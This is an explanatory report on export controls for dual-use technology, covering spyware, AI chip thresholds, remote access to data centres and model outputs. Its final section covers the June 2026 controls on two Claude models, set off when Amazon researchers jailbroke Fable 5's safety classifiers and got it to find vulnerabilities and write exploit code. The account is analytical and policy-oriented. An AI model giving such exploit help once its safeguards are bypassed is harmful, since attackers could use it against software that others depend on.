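- Nobody may use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

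The owner's permission distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in, and inspecting the code would not reveal whether it was given. More than eight years passed between the first control list entry and a rule that took this into account.

Even a well-drafted control list entry only gives a government the power to refuse an export. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to export to dozens of countries, and withdrew it in 2016 after a leak of the company's files exposed its customers.

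### AI chips

The dispute over AI chips has been about where to set the thresholds. In October 2022, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created entry 3A090, which covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second (GB/s) with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 GB/s.

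Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400 GB/s, and the H800, a similarly slowed version of the newer H100. The H800 scored about 15,800 for processing, more than three times the threshold, but the entry did not cover it because its transfer rate was too low. According to CSIS, the Bureau later acknowledged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, and the model's release surprised investors so much that the Nasdaq share index fell 3.1% in a day.

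The Bureau rewrote the entry in October 2023 in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. According to the National Law Review, it removed the transfer rate and kept the processing threshold, so the H800 now needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test was meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer splits a chip that scores 8,000 into four that score 2,000 each, all four fall below a limit of 4,800. But the new entry covered any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600. If each of the four chips measures 300 square millimetres, its density is about 6.7, so the entry would cover it.

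A lower tier covered weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, these were chips with scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or scores of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The Bureau said it wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training AI with military applications. It left out some gaming chips, so the entry made a rough allowance for typical use.

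Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under these limits too. It scores 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier's first limit, and its density of about 2.9 is below the second.

| Rule | Limits | Chip close to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, licence required | Processing of 4,800 or more and transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more | A800: 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2023, main tier | Processing of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | None designed for this tier alone |
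| October 2023, lower tier | Processing of 2,400 or more with density of 1.6 or more, or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 or more | H20: 2,368 and about 2.9 |
| January 2026, eligible for case-by-case review | Processing below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | AMD's MI325X: about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s |

Both redesigned chips avoided the list, but the H800 kept all of the H100's processing score, while the H20 kept only about 15% of it. A chip designer can always stop just short of a limit, so the limit's effect depends on how much performance the buyer loses at that point. The 2022 limit reduced the transfer rate, which Chinese engineers could work around. The 2023 limits removed most of the processing power, although the H20's fast memory still made it useful for running already trained models.

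Because the H20 remained useful, the US government told Nvidia directly in April 2025 that it would need a licence for the chip, even though it was below the published limits. Three months later the government assured the company that sales could resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

#### The position in late 2026

Policy on more powerful chips has since loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, applies to chips below the limits in the last row of the table. These include Nvidia's H200, whose processing score is nearly seven times that of the H20. Exporting the H200 to China still requires a licence, but the Bureau now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

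To qualify, the exporter must show among other things that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips, and shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers.
- The recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment to confirm its specifications.

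The exporter must also name remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. As with the chemical schedules, the technical limit now triggers a review of quantity, recipient and use.

Few of the Nvidia AI chips that the United States approved for sale to China have reached their intended users. The approval covered sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why. The company's forecast for the next quarter excludes such sales, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts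 China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

A November 2026 rule, best known for restricting remote access to chips in foreign data centres, also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

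### The case for lists

Governments keep using technical limits despite this redesigning and rewriting, partly because exporters can apply item-based rules without knowing anyone's intentions. A sales manager at a chip company cannot find out whether a data centre in Shenzhen will train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and the data centre's owner could change its plans next year. A country-wide limit on the chip removes the need to find out, but it also blocks sales for harmless uses such as the shopping assistant.

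Companies also know in advance what a list controls, which is partly a weakness from the government's point of view. Nvidia could spend money designing the H20 chip to stay within the limits because it knew exactly what they were.

Allies can adopt the same text, which may matter even more. A restriction on American machines achieves little if a customer can buy equivalents from Japan or the Netherlands. CSIS found that all US allies apply the lists of the four international groups and that most can add entries of their own. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for certain chip-making equipment, and Japan did the same for 23 types. Rules about users are much harder to copy. The European Union and its members have no equivalent of the American blacklist of foreign companies and must use sanctions instead, while Japan's list of users covers only those involved with weapons of mass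 destruction or certain military uses.

Governments that share a control list can still make different decisions, because each issues its own licences. Wassenaar members agree on common entries by consensus, which is slow compared with the chip industry. The US limits changed twice in the time that Wassenaar may need for one addition. Lists work best for physical products with a few measurable properties that correspond closely to the danger, and they suit AI models much less well.

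### AI models as software and technology

Export lists have no general category for AI. A model, its training data and its algorithms can count as software or as technology, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Some software is listed by name. Other software is usually controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology is controlled if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put it on the list.

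Both tests require a connection with a particular product. A model that a company has trained on radar data to guide a listed missile would probably meet them. A basic learning algorithm usually would not, even if the finished model that uses it is controlled, because the algorithm has many other applications. SIPRI suggests looking for purpose in the stages between the algorithm and the finished model, since people who select and label training data for a weapon leave evidence of what they want the model to do. Many arms manufacturers assemble their own data, which makes the purpose easier to identify.

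Controls on items "specially designed" for military use fail for general-purpose models. A model that can write poems, debug software and analyse satellite images is not specially designed for any of these tasks, though a military may use it for the last. SIPRI concludes that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Information in the public domain is generally exempt, so the lists do not cover many models with published weights.

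Export controls are also harder to enforce on models than on chips. A model can cross a border as a file, with no physical shipment to inspect, so officials must rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

#### The entry for model weights

The United States tried to solve the classification problem by giving model weights their own control-list entry. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new entry for model weights, 4E091. The entry covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

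The entry set its limit at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the total calculation used to train the model. The Bureau had already proposed this figure in 2024 for a reporting requirement. Like a chip's processing score, training compute is a number a company can work out from its records without deciding what the model is good for. It is a poorer guide to danger, though, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in how much information about weapons they can provide.

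The rule did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best published ones. This was a test of marginal risk measured against that baseline, so each stronger open release could have removed more closed models from control.

None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule formally ended 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed 4E091 from the list. Before that removal, in June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and by 1 July it had agreed to lift them, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on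 key Anthropic models* (2026).

#### One model, many kinds of information

An entry for weights would have dealt with only part of the problem anyway. Most people who use a closed model never receive the weights; they send a question to the developer's computers and get an answer. The Bureau has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. But even if the model stays on an American server, its answers go abroad, and an answer may itself be controlled technology.

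Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing export control law already covers AI answers that contain weapons information. The law's definitions depend on what the information enables, so a missile schematic is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot drew it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert who had classified items for the State Department. The testers asked only straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one weapon category. They did not build anything from the answers, so the tests do not show that the information would work.

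The exemption for public information is of limited help because a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private reply to one user is not publication. The same model also gives many answers that no government would want to restrict, such as help with homework. A single classification for the whole model would therefore either leave a missile schematic uncontrolled or require a licence for harmless answers.

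Classifying each answer separately loses the main advantage of a list. An expert may need hours to compare one technical document with the regulations, but a chatbot has only seconds to answer. Whether the information can be shared also depends on the recipient. Information that can go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence may be entirely off limits to a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about where they are. The developer is probably the exporter in law and may be liable for civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering.

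*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends that governments concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, expect imperfect filtering and consider whether foreign models offer the same information. The resulting control list would be much shorter and would cover topics instead of products, but developers would still need to recognise dangerous questions worded to seem innocent.

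The problem is easier to manage inside AI companies. Foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and under US law, giving them controlled information can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Universities and defence contractors have handled this for years with written plans for restricting access, logging activity and training staff. These plans work because an employer, unlike the operator of a public chatbot, knows who is requesting the information.

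## Export controls on end use and end user

A control list can cover only the items its drafters thought to include, and much of what a weapons programme buys is too ordinary to list, such as pumps, machine tools and computers, which have legitimate buyers in every country. In December 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US government announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative because Iraq had built up its weapons programmes partly with Western goods that needed no licence. The rules that followed, which exporters call catch-all controls, require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is going to a forbidden use.

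Suppose a company makes ordinary industrial pumps. It checks the export control list, finds that the pumps are not on it and prepares to ship. Then the buyer's engineer mentions that the pumps will move propellant at a missile plant. The company now needs a licence, which it will probably not get. A competitor can still sell identical pumps to a brewery without one.

### Part 744 and the knowledge standard

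The American catch-all controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Sections 744.2 to 744.4 cover nuclear uses, missiles and certain drones, and chemical and biological weapons. They apply to any commodity, software or technology of US origin and bind both foreign and American companies.

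Section 744.6 forbids Americans to support such weapons programmes anywhere, even if they use no American items or only freely published software. An American who used a downloaded AI model to help a foreign laboratory build a biological weapon would break this rule, although no export list covers the model. This approach suits items that are already too widespread to control, but it doesn't cover a foreigner abroad who uses only foreign items.

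All these sections depend on what the exporter knew. In the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item will go to a forbidden use. An exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer who refuses to say what a product is for, orders equipment that doesn't suit its business, or turns down the installation and training that customers normally want. An exporter who sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping.

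If there is no red flag, the Bureau's guidance generally lets an exporter rely on what the customer says. This lets ordinary trade continue, since few sellers of pumps could afford to investigate every buyer. But a buyer who lies, has a plausible business and places an unremarkable order can leave the exporter with no "knowledge", and therefore no duty to apply for a licence.

The government may know something the exporter doesn't, perhaps from an intelligence report. The Bureau can then tell the company, orally or in writing, that a transaction "could involve" a forbidden use or user. The company then needs a licence for goods it could otherwise have shipped freely. Lawyers call the written version an "is informed" letter. The Bureau only has to see a risk of a forbidden use, which is much easier to establish than an exporter's knowledge.

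Such a letter can take effect in a day, whereas a new list entry may take years. The government used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China, and the June 2026 controls on two of Anthropic's models also began with a letter. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and the Bureau does not have to publish it. Competitors may keep selling the same thing without knowing that the government considers it dangerous.

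### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people subject to export restrictions, usually a licence requirement for most or all goods under US jurisdiction. It is the main user-based rule in American export control. Exporters can search it in seconds, which avoids the difficulty of proving a purpose. The list includes Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that the Bureau accused of trying to acquire American items for China's military modernisation.

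The list's wording was a poor guide to how much a listed company could buy, because that depended on how the Bureau of Industry and Security treated licence applications. The Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year states that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly for the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025 the Bureau granted 16. It also added 142 names to the list during the year.

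Violations can be expensive. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for exporting to a listed party. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million for selling chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China.

A listed company can evade restrictions by trading through a company that isn't on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own a stake of 50% or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). After trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Report Export Rule Breakers*. Until it ends, an unlisted subsidiary does not automatically fall under its parent's restrictions,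 though the relationship should make an exporter suspicious.

### The European rules

The European Union's catch-alls are in Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Four of its articles let authorities control items that are missing from the common EU list:

| Article | Items | Reason for control | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unlisted dual-use items | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles to deliver them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods | A notice from the national authority, or the exporter's own awareness |
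| 5 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | Internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law | A notice from the national authority, or the exporter's own awareness |
| 9 | Unlisted dual-use items that one member state chooses to control | Public security, including preventing terrorism, or human rights | A national measure, such as a national list |
| 10 | Items on another member state's national list | Uses that raise concerns about public security or human rights | A notice from the exporter's own national authority |

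Under Articles 4 and 5, an exporter who becomes aware of a forbidden use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state may extend this duty to exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use.

Article 5 responds to spyware sales like Hacking Team's. Its controls depend partly on how the customer will use the product, unlike the Wassenaar entry for intrusion software. But the product must still be "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data, so the article may not cover a general-purpose analysis program that a secret police force adapts for such surveillance. Exporters must also rely on their own due diligence to find out whether a customer will use the product for repression, and a ministry that plans to spy on its critics is unlikely to tell them.

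Articles 9 and 10 let one member state act without waiting for the others. The Netherlands used Article 9 for its 2023 controls on chip-making equipment. Article 10 then allows another member state to block an exporter from shipping the same equipment from that state's territory, but only case by case.

### Renting chips from abroad

The largest recent experiment with use-based control concerns AI chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing time from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, send its data over the internet and get a trained model back. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity this way was not an export, and reaffirmed the decision in 2014. Chinese companies used this gap. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls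 Update*, the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's restricted A100 chips through third parties.

The Bureau's interim final rule on remote access, a type of rule that the government can put into effect before taking public comments, came into force on 19 November 2026. It adds section 744.24 to the catch-alls. This section requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

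The rule covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group consists of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The location of the data centre does not matter. The rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, and a German company's subsidiary headquartered in China.

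"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that the Bureau uses for individual chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s if the scores add up. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, for about two months to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A customer renting just under the limit would need about five months for the same training run, assuming equal efficiency. The limit would therefore mostly slow down developers of that kind of model, but it would be a much greater obstacle to training the largest models of 2026.

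Dividing the chips among several buildings would be an obvious way to avoid the limit, so the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The performance-density test addresses a similar workaround for single chips. A customer could still rent from unconnected operators, but training one model across sites without a fast link between them is difficult.

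#### What suppliers must find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. An exporter selling to a data centre in Malaysia has to ask who the data centre's own customers are, who their parent companies are and how much computing they will receive. This duty goes well beyond the usual guidance, which lets a seller who sees no red flags rely on what the buyer says.

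The chips remain controlled when they are built into other equipment. Many US export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, but this rule does not, so a server assembled in Taiwan around a covered chip is still controlled.

The rule also covers later changes of use or user. US export law treats such a change within the same foreign country as a transfer, even if the item does not move. If a data centre starts by serving local hospitals and later rents out more than the permitted amount to a Chinese AI company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers when the Bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

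#### The exemption for recommendations

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau's reason is that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". This is an unusually pure use-based rule, because the same Chinese company can rent the same chips in the same building, and whether the supplier needs a licence depends on what the chips are computing.

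The exemption makes the controls much less over-inclusive, because recommendations are a large and mostly harmless use of AI chips. But it is hard to enforce. Companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run recommendation feeds and also train language models, and both can run on the same hardware. A data-centre operator can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Unless it inspects the customer's software or data, which customers have good commercial reasons to refuse, it may have to accept the customer's declaration of what the chips are used for.

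#### Five whole countries

The same rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. This measure is much blunter because it applies whatever the use, so a Brazilian weather service has to apply just as a smuggler's front company does. It restricts a whole country because of what some buyers there might do, and so produces the same kinds of error as a whole-item label.

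The rule distinguishes between users only by exempting American companies. Exporters must report their shipments to these companies every month (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Secretary can add further countries, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the Bureau gives no country-by-country account of its evidence for a higher risk of diversion. Without one, outsiders can't judge how many honest buyers the measure affects for each diversion it prevents. The reasoning behind the measure is still sound, because if officials can't tell which Malaysian buyers will pass chips on, requiring all of them to apply at least gives officials a chance to check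 them.

### How often anyone checks

Enforcing a use-based rule requires finding out how people use the item, which the Bureau does through end-use checks. A specialist in the United States picks a shipment or buyer that looks risky, and an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared. A pre-licence check happens before shipment, and a post-shipment verification happens afterwards. The result is favourable, unfavourable or "unverified". An unverified result means the official could not complete the check, for example, because the buyer could not be found or refused entry.

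The Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year. Officials therefore judged the buyer from documents for most licences.

Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. They work from embassies and consulates in seven locations, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Each location averages around 230 checks a year, or nearly one every working day. Some members of Congress have questioned whether the Bureau has the resources for its growing workload, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Bureau took over controls on certain firearms in 2020, and the government has made more use of export controls on Russia and China.

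The Bureau selects far fewer exports to China for checks than its worldwide total suggests. In the 2024 fiscal year it selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or about one in 10,000, according to figures in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). If random checks were the only way to get caught, the penalty would have to be about 10,000 times the profit to deter a smuggler.

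The real odds are better than that, because the Bureau aims its checks at suspicious shipments and most exports are of no military interest. Investigators also use tips, shipping records and companies' own disclosures. But the auditors found that the Bureau did not always follow up even the cases it had selected. Of 642 verifications approved over five years, 99 were still open in its tracking system, and officials had never carried out 23 of them. The Bureau's managers learned of this backlog from the audit. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put parties with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list.

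The Bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of its work. That is a fair point about enforcement in general, but when a rule depends on use, the other parts mostly happen after something has gone wrong.

An earlier audit covered goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus. Officials made 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Of these, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so officials could not tell what had happened in about one case in seven, even after visiting in person. Because staff had chosen these cases for their risk, the results do not show how often exports in general are diverted.

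Specialists chose cases haphazardly. They searched through millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets, and most of those the auditors interviewed did not know of or use the Bureau's guide to high-risk transactions. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another looked at shipments up to five years old, and those goods may have since moved elsewhere.

Officials also need the cooperation of the country they are visiting. The Bureau keeps an Unverified List of parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm, and exporters face extra restrictions when dealing with them. Under a policy from October 2022, the Bureau can begin the process of listing a party if a check has not taken place within 60 days of its request. Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official at the Bureau, told the Senate that it added 63 parties in 2023, including 31 in China that it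 listed because nobody had scheduled their checks in time. Restricting users when officials cannot check the use gives honest companies a reason to press their government to let inspectors in.

### What an exporter can know after delivery

Advanced chips are valuable enough to motivate elaborate fraud. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the three was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro. If the charges are true, one of the exporter's own board members had "knowledge" of the diversion, and better customer screening by its compliance staff would not have been enough.

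US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau does not name Megaspeed as a reason for the November rule, and the suspicions remain unproven.

An honest exporter has few ways to find out what happens to its chips. It can require the buyer to promise not to resell them, ask for confirmation each year, or notice a repair request from an unexpected address. But a buyer that has already paid has little reason to answer questions, and it can sell, move or rent out the chips without the exporter knowing.

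Rented computing is easier to follow in one respect, because a data-centre operator has a continuing relationship with the customer. The operator receives regular payments, can measure the computing power it supplies and can cut the customer off, whereas a chipmaker can't take back a chip it has sold. The November rule therefore places duties on the party best able to carry them out. The operator also earns money from the customer, though, and may prefer not to look closely at who owns a new company with a large budget. Treating wilful ignorance as knowledge is meant to deal with this, but a prosecutor must still show that the operator avoided the truth rather than simply missed it.

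### Reactions to the November rule

Supporters of the change have mostly argued that physical controls made little sense without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for entities that can't buy the chips. The Bureau presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls, since a Chinese company already needed a licence to have such chips shipped to it.

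Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises the industry, calls some of the Bureau's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". This matters to operators who rented chips to Chinese customers while the Bureau's official position was that doing so was not an export. The firm also advises companies to consider sending the Bureau comments on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. It suggests that operators with several sites consider separating computing for restricted customers from the rest, which would make the limit easier to monitor but use the hardware less efficiently.

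The way the rule was made has also drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written. A week before the announcement, Powers wrote in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Less engagement is awkward for a rule that relies on companies to investigate their own customers, because they will need to ask the Bureau how much investigation is enough.

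Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Congress may change the legal basis in the meantime. The November rule reaches rented computing only indirectly, through licences for the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Bureau could then require a licence for the rental even if nobody shipped or transferred a chip.

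## The June 2026 export controls on two Claude models

The Commerce Department restricted remote access to two AI models while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

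### One model in two versions

Anthropic had released both products three days earlier, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted partners find and fix flaws in important software before attackers do. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for the general public.

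Fable's safeguards include safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the risky ones. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

How dangerous Fable 5 was therefore depended on how well its safeguards worked. With them working, the public got a good general assistant with no unusual hacking ability, but if someone removed them completely, the public would in effect have Mythos 5.

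### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Some weeks before the launch, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The White House threatened export controls over access by a company with ties to China, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a telecoms company as soon as the government asked, without being threatened with export controls.

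Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies' models.

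Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives differing accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline.

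The licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans' access to the two models too. Its less powerful models stayed available.

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned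 the next day.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on the users as well as the product. Anthropic and the government knew which organisations would have Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

### What the jailbreak added

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak added little risk, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. To check this, Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation.

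If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denies a Chinese hacker very little. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had found the flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But the tests covered only what Fable 5 had done in the report, so they could not rule out that a more persistent attacker might extend the method to abilities that only the underlying model has. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour.

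Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

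The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much honest programmers lost. The security gain may also be small, because Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests and was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. On Anthropic's own evidence, the change mostly protects against someone building on the technique later. It also helped end the shutdown, which probably mattered more to users than the requests they lost.

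### The administration's case

Officials were reasonably alarmed. Anthropic had repeatedly said that the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and then a credible partner reported a way past the safeguards meant to contain them. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

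David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

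Anthropic also said the government had approved Fable's release. Even if it had, officials could change their minds after learning of a new weakness. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on releasing advanced models, and officials said Anthropic had not honoured it.

An administration official also told Axios that other models had not exceeded the bar Mythos set, so they did not count as national security threats and were not controlled. This is compatible with Anthropic's tests, because GPT-5.5 might match what Amazon got out of Fable 5 and still fall well short of what the underlying model could do without safeguards.

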